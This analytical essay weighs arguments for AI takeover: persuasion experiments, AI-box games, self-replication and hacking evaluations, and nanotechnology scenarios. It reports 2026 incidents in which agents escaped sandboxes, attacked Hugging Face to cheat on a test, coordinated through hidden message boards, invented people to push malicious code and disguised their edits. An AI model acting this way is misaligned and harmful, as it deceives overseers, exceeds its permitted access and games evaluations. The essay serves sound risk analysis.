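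Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky, who was playing the AI, out of the box in March 2002. David McFadzean also let him out in July, with $20 at stake, but Yudkowsky (2002) told the programmer Hal Finney in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that it took about four hours.

Yudkowsky then published rules for future games. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. Gatekeepers must keep talking until the time is up, but they may refuse for any reason or none. If they demand a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one. Afterwards, neither side may reveal anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted the secrecy so that sceptics couldn't read the conversation and tell themselves that they would have held out.

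He later said he had played three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two. Other people have also had mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and called winning as the AI "ridiculously easy". The player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost, despite getting the gatekeeper to release nanobots the AI had designed. In reality that would have been an escape, but the rules don't count it as one.

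If the players were honest, these games show that someone who has firmly resolved to refuse can change their mind in one conversation. A human played the AI, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive. This supports the maximalists' case, and the AI player's losses do little to weaken that support, since a superintelligence might have won those games too.

We can't estimate from the games how often this kind of persuasion would work. Three wins in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, even if the gatekeepers had been chosen at random. But Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a real AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Such people find arguments about AI interesting, which a bored security guard might not. In the early games, releasing the AI also cost a gatekeeper no more than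 $20 and endangered nobody.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the winning argument would have worked in a real laboratory. One participant in the forum thread *AI in a box* had a friend who doubted that Yudkowsky had kept to the rules. When a similar complaint came up on the mailing list in 2002, Yudkowsky answered that gatekeepers have the final say on violations and must themselves announce that they let the AI out. These rules protect gatekeepers against cheating, but they could still forget during the game that the stakes are imaginary. Finney proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firmly the gatekeeper intended to refuse. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

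The rules also give one person sole authority over the release. In another forum discussion, *The AI Box Experiment*, a poster called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample: many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet few get out that way. Prisons have checks on their guards and punish disloyal ones, and convincing a whole system can be much harder than convincing one person. A laboratory that wanted to confine an AI could copy these safeguards, but it would also have to stop the AI from winning over its staff one at a time.

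### Debaters against machines

Since 2025, researchers have published much larger experiments on persuasion, with methods that others can check. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* reports one with 900 participants, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than human opponents in 64 per cent of debates. The opponents were ordinary members of the public, so the experiment did not show how an AI would do against experts.

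*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

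The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, since the best in each expert group won up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the contest's proposals themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

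| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their score rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect clearly above the AI's average.

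The AI's lead came from the length and speed of its messages. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. A sceptic can fairly say that the experiment showed the AI writes very fast and gave no evidence that it understands people better than they understand themselves.

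But an AI with a text channel would keep its speed, so the advantage is real. The result also means that, at equal length and speed, models from 2025 and 2026 were already about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. A superintelligence would have to improve on that, and the experiment can't show how much improvement is possible.

Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. An AI that made claims regardless of whether they were true would therefore have been at little disadvantage in these conversations.

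### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could get people to give up money, not just move a slider on a screen. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

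The first version of the study, from June 2026, described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the revised version says more than three times. Both ratios are uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, at about 15 pence with a range of 11 to 18.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

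Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version changed opinions and how many extra signatures it collected. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The AI was getting sympathisers to act more than it was turning opponents into activists, so we can't infer an AI's power to recruit helpers from its power to change minds. This slightly strengthens the maximalist's case, since an AI that can find people who already sympathise with it may not need to convert anybody.

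*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came somewhat closer to getting people to act against their own interests. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, or read a set of one-sided cards. They then chose between two investment funds or two food supplements, or took a side on a public policy, and could put a small bonus behind their choice. The model changed what people believed and did, though its success varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded.

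The funds and the supplements were fictitious, and the most a participant could give up was a bonus of a few pounds. Akbulut and colleagues point out that doing people real harm in an experiment would be unethical, which rules out a direct test of whether an AI can get people to ruin themselves. Researchers could in principle test whether it can recruit lasting allies, but no participant in these experiments was asked to do anything for longer than one session.

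### Do the effects last, and do they grow?

Persuading people is less useful to a superintelligence if the effect soon fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments rate the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more.

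More of the effect remained after a shorter gap. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. The two follow-ups suggest that one chat still has an effect months later, but only a small one. This would limit an AI that had a single conversation in which to win someone over. An AI that people talked to every day could renew the effect, but nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

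The 2025 study is also the best evidence on whether persuasion grows with capability. It covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasion. If that trend continued, a model trained with a million times as much computing would move opinions by about 9.5 points more, which is a lot in an election but far short of controlling what people think.

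But the line is a poor guide to a superintelligence. Among models that AI companies had put through final training with their own methods, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the final stage of training. So training matters more than size, and a system that could redesign its own training might improve much faster than the line predicts.

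In the 2025 study, giving the models information about the participant made them less than half a point more persuasive, though many people fear that personal knowledge of the target would be the main source of an AI's persuasiveness. In the debates that eWeek describes, however, GPT-4 was considerably more persuasive when it tailored its arguments. I put more weight on the 2025 study, which was larger and tried several methods of personalisation. But the models in it had little information beyond a person's opinions, age and politics, far less than an AI would have after reading someone's private messages for a year.

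### A few people out of billions

In all these experiments, the persuader had unusually favourable conditions. The researchers paid people to sit through the conversation, and participants heard from one persuader at a time. Akbulut and colleagues forbade theirs to leave the browser window, so that nobody could look up the invented organisations. Outside a laboratory, people can close the chat, ask a colleague or put the same question to another AI, and rivals can argue back. If people have persuasive AIs of their own, a hostile one would be competing with others that are equally or almost equally persuasive. It would also have to reach its targets through platforms that may check who is writing.

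The maximalist's best answer is that a takeover doesn't require a majority. An election campaign needs millions of people, but an AI that wants someone to sign for a parcel needs one. If each person it contacts has an independent probability p of becoming a helper, the chance of finding at least one among N people is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose only one person in a million would agree to help the AI. After a million conversations, it has a 63 per cent chance of having found a helper, and after five million, more than 99 per cent. This argument depends on the most willing person, not the typical one, so average effects on opinion are almost irrelevant to it.

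The same arithmetic also works against the AI. Suppose that one person in a thousand reports a suspicious request. The AI should then expect about a thousand reports before it finds its first helper. Contacting more people doesn't improve the ratio of helpers to reports. To improve it, the AI would need to judge in advance who is likely to help, or ask only for things that nobody would find suspicious, such as ordinary paid work, for which it would mostly need money.

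The effect of the reports depends on whether anyone acts on them. A confined AI whose operators can read its messages would have trouble surviving even one report. An AI that had already copied itself elsewhere could survive many, because the people who received them might not know which machine to switch off.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they believed humans are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

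That reasoning now looks weaker, because trained humans with strong incentives lost clearly to AI at changing opinions and raising donations. They cannot have been at the limit of persuasion in text conversations of this kind. The prediction still stands, because Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated such results. In *AI as Normal Technology* they objected to earlier tests in which people merely stated a belief or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity of their own accord. The same objection applies to a donation from a £1 bonus. The researchers had also disabled pasting, so the debaters had to type every word. A team that could paste in prepared answers might have closed much of the gap, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers teams with such simple tools.

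A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, claims that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites the GPT-4 debates, but those were about opinions and so don't bear on self-interest. Its stronger evidence is a handful of cases in which people killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, and one in which a man set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot may have encouraged him. If the chatbots did contribute, some people will act disastrously against their own interests after talking to a fairly weak AI that had no plan to harm them. That would support the argument about a few people out of billions.

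Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be better than trained humans at winning people over. An AI that merely succeeded at this wouldn't refute them, since cult leaders and fraudsters have talked people out of their savings, and sometimes their lives, for centuries. It would have to succeed clearly more often than they do with similar people, and no ethical experiment could make that comparison.

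## Acting through computer networks

An AI may not need to persuade anyone if its messages can reach other computers. Renting a server, paying a bill and ordering a machine part can all be done by sending the right messages, and usually a program acts on them without a person reading them. Through a text channel to the Internet, an AI can access much of what people buy, rent or steal online, while the same channel to one careful programmer gives it very little.

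An AI attempting a takeover would mainly try to get computing time, money, accounts and paid human labour. Each of these helps it get the others. It can use money to rent servers, and copies of it running there can do more paid work. It can also pay people to run ordinary errands. Getting started is harder, because banks and cloud companies usually ask for proof of identity, which an AI doesn't have.

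Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a piece of software. To do so it needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. The model tried several ways of getting money, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it and got the account without paying.

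An AI that can't buy access to a server could also break into one. This avoids the identity checks, but the owner may notice and take the server back.

### Leaving the developer's machines

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it run commands. The model's parameters, or weights, usually stay on the developer's servers, while the commands run in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer. An agent that gets out of its sandbox can reach other systems, but the developer can still shut it down by stopping the model. To escape the developer's control, the agent has to move the weights to computers the developer doesn't control.

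Researchers call this self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent installing on other machines, without human supervision, a working copy of its weights, its application code and the software they run on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the job into obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying the system onto a new machine and keeping access to that machine.

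All of this is harder for a larger model. A model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, takes up N × b / 8 bytes. The leading companies do not publish the size of their best models, so the large model in this table is invented, with ten trillion parameters at 4 bits each. The small one has 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The table assumes chips with 80 gigabytes of memory that rent for $2 an hour, and an upload speed of one gigabit per second.

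| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 54 gigabytes | 5,000 gigabytes |
| Chips | 1 | about 64 |
| Rent per month | about $1,400 | about $92,000 |
| Time to upload | 7 minutes | 11 hours |

The large model could keep some of its weights on slower storage, but it would then run far more slowly. Its 64 chips also need fast connections between them, so 64 stolen machines in different countries would work poorly. A security team is also more likely to notice an 11-hour upload than a 7-minute one. Better software might fit the same ability on fewer chips, but until it does, the models that are easiest to hide will also be the least able to operate on their own.

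A model that cannot read its own weights might train a successor instead. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested several ways for a language model to reproduce, including teaching a "child" model with text the parent writes. Small models can replicate in principle, and even evolve. Hintze judges that reproduction by teaching is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model.

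The copies also have to survive. Suppose each copy sets up a new one every ten days on average, and people find it and shut it down after eight. Each copy then leaves 0.8 successors, and one escaped AI leads to about five copies in total (1 / (1 − 0.8)) before the line dies out. If people take 20 days instead, each copy leaves two successors, and the number of copies doubles about every two weeks. A small change in how fast people find the copies can therefore determine whether they die out or spread.

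### What the tests found

AISI uses RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to measure the skills needed for self-replication. The tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and keep access to it.

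AISI nevertheless thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AISI also had no evidence yet of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The test tasks were simplified versions of the real ones. Mythos 5's failure to pay for a phone number is a small sign that getting money is harder for models in the real world than in tests, where they do it fairly well.

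By May 2026, models could also do the later steps under easy conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested three versions of Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Each version broke into a vulnerable server and installed a complete working copy of itself there, and the copy did the same to another server. The largest version had 122 billion parameters, so all three were much closer in size to the table's small column than to its large one.

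Palisade also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These could not read their own weights, so they had to install a Qwen model instead. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives the success rate as about 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and 81 per cent for the later Claude Opus 4.6. That is very fast progress at breaking into a server and setting up an AI on it, but it is little evidence of whether Opus could take its own weights from Anthropic, which would probably be the hardest step.

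Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that it may soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's researchers stressed in Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) that they had made their test servers vulnerable on purpose. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, says such test environments are often "like soft jelly", and that even moderate monitoring could make the results look much less scary. Other researchers, cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, think the ability to make a copy matters much less than an AI's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools. Spreading to thousands of computers is plausible for a model the size of Qwen, but much less so for one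 that needs dozens of fast, closely connected chips.

Longer attacks are a better test of whether an AI can move through an organisation's network. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over completely, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

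A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously solved this simulation, which involves industrial control systems.

These networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender, an intruder would complete them all unnoticed only about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

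### Agents on real systems

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents very hard hacking exercises in sandboxes that should have had no Internet access, and the agents had weaker safeguards than its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had found a way onto the Internet during training in May and had begun leaving messages for one another. In early July they overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, deleting the messages in the process. By 8 July, agents had regained Internet access and set up a new message board.

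About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), whose organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the incident with METR. The attacking agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

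The agents did all this to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the answers. But some had read online that the scorer also checks how an agent got its answer, so they kept looking for a way around that check. They failed to work out that OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

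OpenAI began investigating only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

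The incident led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and disclosed on 30 July that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no Internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of a company's data and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real Internet but decided that it was not, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The malicious software it published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then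 stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic stresses that the models did not copy themselves elsewhere or deliberately try to escape, and that they used basic techniques against weaknesses such as poor passwords. The success of such basic techniques makes the break-ins less impressive as hacking. It also weakens O'Reilly's objection, since some real companies turned out to be about as easy to break into as the test environments.

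AISI found a similar problem in its own tests, in which it had deliberately given agents Internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

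AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no real-world harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task appear impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The comparison fits because the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks in ways nobody wanted.

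### Has any AI operated independently?

An AI would be operating independently if a complete copy of it ran on machines that neither its developer nor its testers controlled, and if it obtained its own computing power and could replace any that it lost. To count as sustained, the operation should also continue after people who know about it have tried to shut it down, because otherwise a program forgotten on a server would qualify.

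| Case | Who supplied the computing? | Did the model copy itself elsewhere? | How did it come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's experiment | Palisade | Yes, onto test servers | It was a planned test |
| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | None reported | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, then an alert at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models | Anthropic and its testing partner | No | A later review of the records |
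| AISI's agents | AISI and the developers | None reported | An alert during testing |

None of these cases meets the standard. Palisade's models come closest on copying, but only on machines set up for the purpose. OpenAI's agents come closest on persistence, because their work could outlast any one of them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the message board passed its work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. At AISI, too, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. But this works only while somebody keeps starting new agents, as OpenAI did when it resumed its tests after the repairs in July.

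The incidents still went further than many people expected. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this extensive and severe. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. The incidents show that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to break into a well-known technology company, or to invent several people to deceive a stranger.

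Sceptics can answer that the agents had help that the strong claim rules out. They had free computing, hacking tools and a working computer of their own, and their developers had removed some of the usual safeguards. Sceptics can add that the agents were found and stopped, but this argument is weaker because detection was slow. AISI took three days to notice and OpenAI took weeks, while Anthropic found break-ins from as early as April only when it looked for them in July. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

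It is also hard to infer much from the fact that none of these agents set itself up independently, because their goal was to pass a test and moving to another company's servers would not have helped. An agent with the goal of surviving might have used the same access differently. But Palisade explicitly told its models to replicate, and they still needed servers that someone had made easy to break into.

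A large model might do better to stay in its developer's data centre, which already has the weights and enough chips, and where the developer pays for the electricity. An AI with control of the right systems could run extra copies there without uploading anything or earning any money. The administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained in July was a step in that direction, though OpenAI does not report that they used it to run copies of themselves. Such copies would still depend on the developer, which could switch off the machines once it discovered them. OpenAI has responded by tightening access to its models' weights and putting much more computing into monitoring its agents' reasoning.

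## Designing new technology without experiments

An AI running on its developer's computers, or on rented ones, stops working if somebody switches them off. In the best-known maximalist scenario, it ends this dependence by inventing microscopic machines that reproduce themselves and can build almost anything. It works out the design by calculation, then emails instructions to a laboratory that unwittingly makes the first parts. Aaronson complained of having read this story for fifteen years.

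Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can do. DNA carries the instructions for making proteins, and companies sell both DNA and proteins to order. An AI that could predict how any chain folds might therefore design proteins for its own purposes and order them from these companies.

An early version appears at the end of *That Alien Message*. The humans take about a century to solve the aliens' equivalent of the protein-folding problem. They then send orders to the aliens' laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the vials that arrive. The contents assemble themselves into simple machines, which build better machines, which build still better ones. The humans think about 60 billion times faster than their victims, so the three days that pass for the aliens between the first conversation and the end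 are half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky had already described a version set on Earth, in a chapter he drafted in 2007 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The AI in it thinks a million times faster than people, so it can do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He imagined that once it could solve protein folding, it might need only a week to get "rapid infrastructure", a way of acting on the physical world as fast as it thinks. He compared the plan to how hackers combine several weak flaws to get full control of a computer, and said that an AI with so long to think might find something better.

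Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), the version most people quote, claims that a sufficiently powerful mind with a moderately good channel to the world will not find it hard to become independent of human infrastructure. In his example, someone who doesn't know an AI is involved combines proteins, which form a "first-stage nanofactory". The nanofactory builds "diamondoid bacteria", which live on sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

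All three versions need the following to be true:

- Calculation can replace most of the trial and error in designing the machines.
- The design works at the first attempt, or very soon after it.
- Existing suppliers can make the parts.
- Small, crude machines can build better ones.

### Drexler's idea and what people have built

The idea for these machines comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins as a first step towards building with molecules in general. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", tiny mobile devices that bond atoms into any stable pattern someone specifies. This is called molecular nanotechnology, a much narrower term than "nanotechnology". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the subject, counts carbon nanotubes and folded DNA structures as nanotechnology, but not as atomically precise manufacturing,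 because nobody can program them to build large objects.

Scientists have built several things at the scale of atoms and molecules, none of which makes copies of itself. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials with single xenon atoms. Chemists have built molecular "cars" with a top speed of about 300 nanometres an hour, so slow that one would take eight years to cross a finger. Others have folded DNA into boxes and used a DNA device to target tumours in mice.

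titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) looked for the science behind Yudkowsky's phrase. It appeared in no scientific paper, and the earliest use titotal could find was a tweet by Yudkowsky from 2021. But researchers had seriously tried to build machines from diamond-like materials, which are very strong and stiff. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s, hoped to place atoms one after another by mechanical force, then assemble complex structures, then do this on a large scale. It expected to reach that point by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

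Nearly everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. The only experimental team, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. The instrument's tip has to keep its exact atomic shape. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the sample, but diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to another material to repair it and then move it back. The team switched to silicon, and the diamond project gradually ended. titotal called the field "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the current pace, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

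The field has revived since then. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, inverts the usual microscope arrangement by placing molecular tools on a flat surface and bringing a piece of silicon down to them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), its researchers placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it. In 2023 titotal wrote that placing even one such pair had proved too hard, which is no longer true.

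But the experiments with carbon pairs took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero and used a room-sized machine for the positioning. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on a cryonics website, points out that Drexler never denied that molecular manufacturing would also need error correction, automation and many kinds of reaction. Enthusiasts' forecasts have also been too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay on the blog Soft Machines, notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected it around 2025 and concludes that Drexler's programme "remains largely unrealised".

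### Calculation in place of experiment

One of the collaboration's simulations shows the uses and limits of calculation. The researchers designed a tool to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In the simulation, the atoms readily bonded to the surface, but when the tool pulled back, they tended to come away with it. titotal compares this to laying bricks with a hand glued to each one. The best version of the tool failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time.

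titotal found the later result hard to believe. An experiment could have settled the matter, but nobody could run one, because nobody could see the diamond surface well enough to know whether the atoms had stayed. Years of calculation about the best tool turned out to be of little use for building anything. A maximalist can fairly reply that the lesson about diamond is now in print. An AI that had read Moriarty's account would start with silicon, as the company in Ottawa did. It could not read about problems that nobody has run into yet.

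A superintelligence might try to replace experiments with accurate simulations. The laws of quantum mechanics that govern molecules are well known, but solving their equations exactly is impossibly slow for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations. The time taken by CCSD(T), a standard accurate method, grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, so a molecule twice as large takes 2⁷, or 128, times as long. The time taken by density functional theory (DFT), a common faster method, grows roughly as the third power.

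| Size of the molecule | Cost with CCSD(T) | Cost with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 128 | 8 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 64 |
| 10 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

The computing that CCSD(T) requires grows with the seventh power of a molecule's size, so a thousand times as much computing would let it handle a molecule only about 2.7 times as large. With the same increase, DFT could handle one ten times as large, but it is less accurate, and the collaboration's simulations of the carbon tool relied on it.

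This limit comes from the method, and a superintelligence might find a better one. There are already versions of CCSD(T) whose computing time grows much more slowly with the size of the system, because they treat electrons that are far apart more crudely. titotal also objects that good simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One reader answered that this isn't long for a patient AI, which seems right if the AI can get time on a supercomputer.

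AlphaFold is the best evidence that a learned shortcut can make the calculation unnecessary. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments can measure them, without solving the quantum equations. Yudkowsky remarks in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and that this question is less common now. He deserves credit for treating the problem as solvable in 2008, since an AI far short of superintelligence later solved it.

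However, AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured, one at a time, over roughly fifty years, and it does worse on proteins with few known relatives. It got a great deal out of past experiments, but it still depended on them. The archive of structures is public, and an AI with a text channel would start with all of it. But there is no comparable archive for diamond-like machines, because nobody has made any.

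The AI in the 2008 scenario had to design new proteins that do particular jobs, as well as predict their shapes. Researchers can now measure how often such designs work. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, found that 19 per cent of the proteins they tested attached to the intended target, about a hundred times the earlier rate. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, reported an average of about 46 per cent. This fast progress favours the maximalists, but attaching to a target is among the simplest things a protein can do, and a machine needs many parts that move and work together.

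### Working the first time

Suppose a machine needs ten new parts and each design has an independent 46 per cent chance of working. All ten would work about once in 2,400 attempts. An AI could instead order ten versions of each part, which would give it a 98 per cent chance of having at least one working version of every part. But it would not know which versions worked, and there are ten billion ways to combine them, so somebody has to test the parts. The person in Yudkowsky's story who mixes the proteins could report that nothing had happened, but could not find out why without a laboratory.

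Human engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. In 2012 NASA lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars from a hovering rocket platform. It could not test the whole landing system on Earth, where the gravity and air are different, but it had tested the components many times. Computer chip designers know the physics, simulate everything they can and have decades of experience, but in a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 per cent of projects had a chip that worked first time. Many of the faults were mistakes in logic that a smarter designer might have avoided, so a superintelligence should do better than 14 per cent, but nobody can tell how much better it would do with a kind of machine that has never existed.

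*AGI Ruin* itself says that training an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive. Yudkowsky concludes that any AI able to build it must be good at problems far from those it practised on. He uses this to argue that making AI safe is hard, but it also shows how capable the AI in his scenario would have to be.

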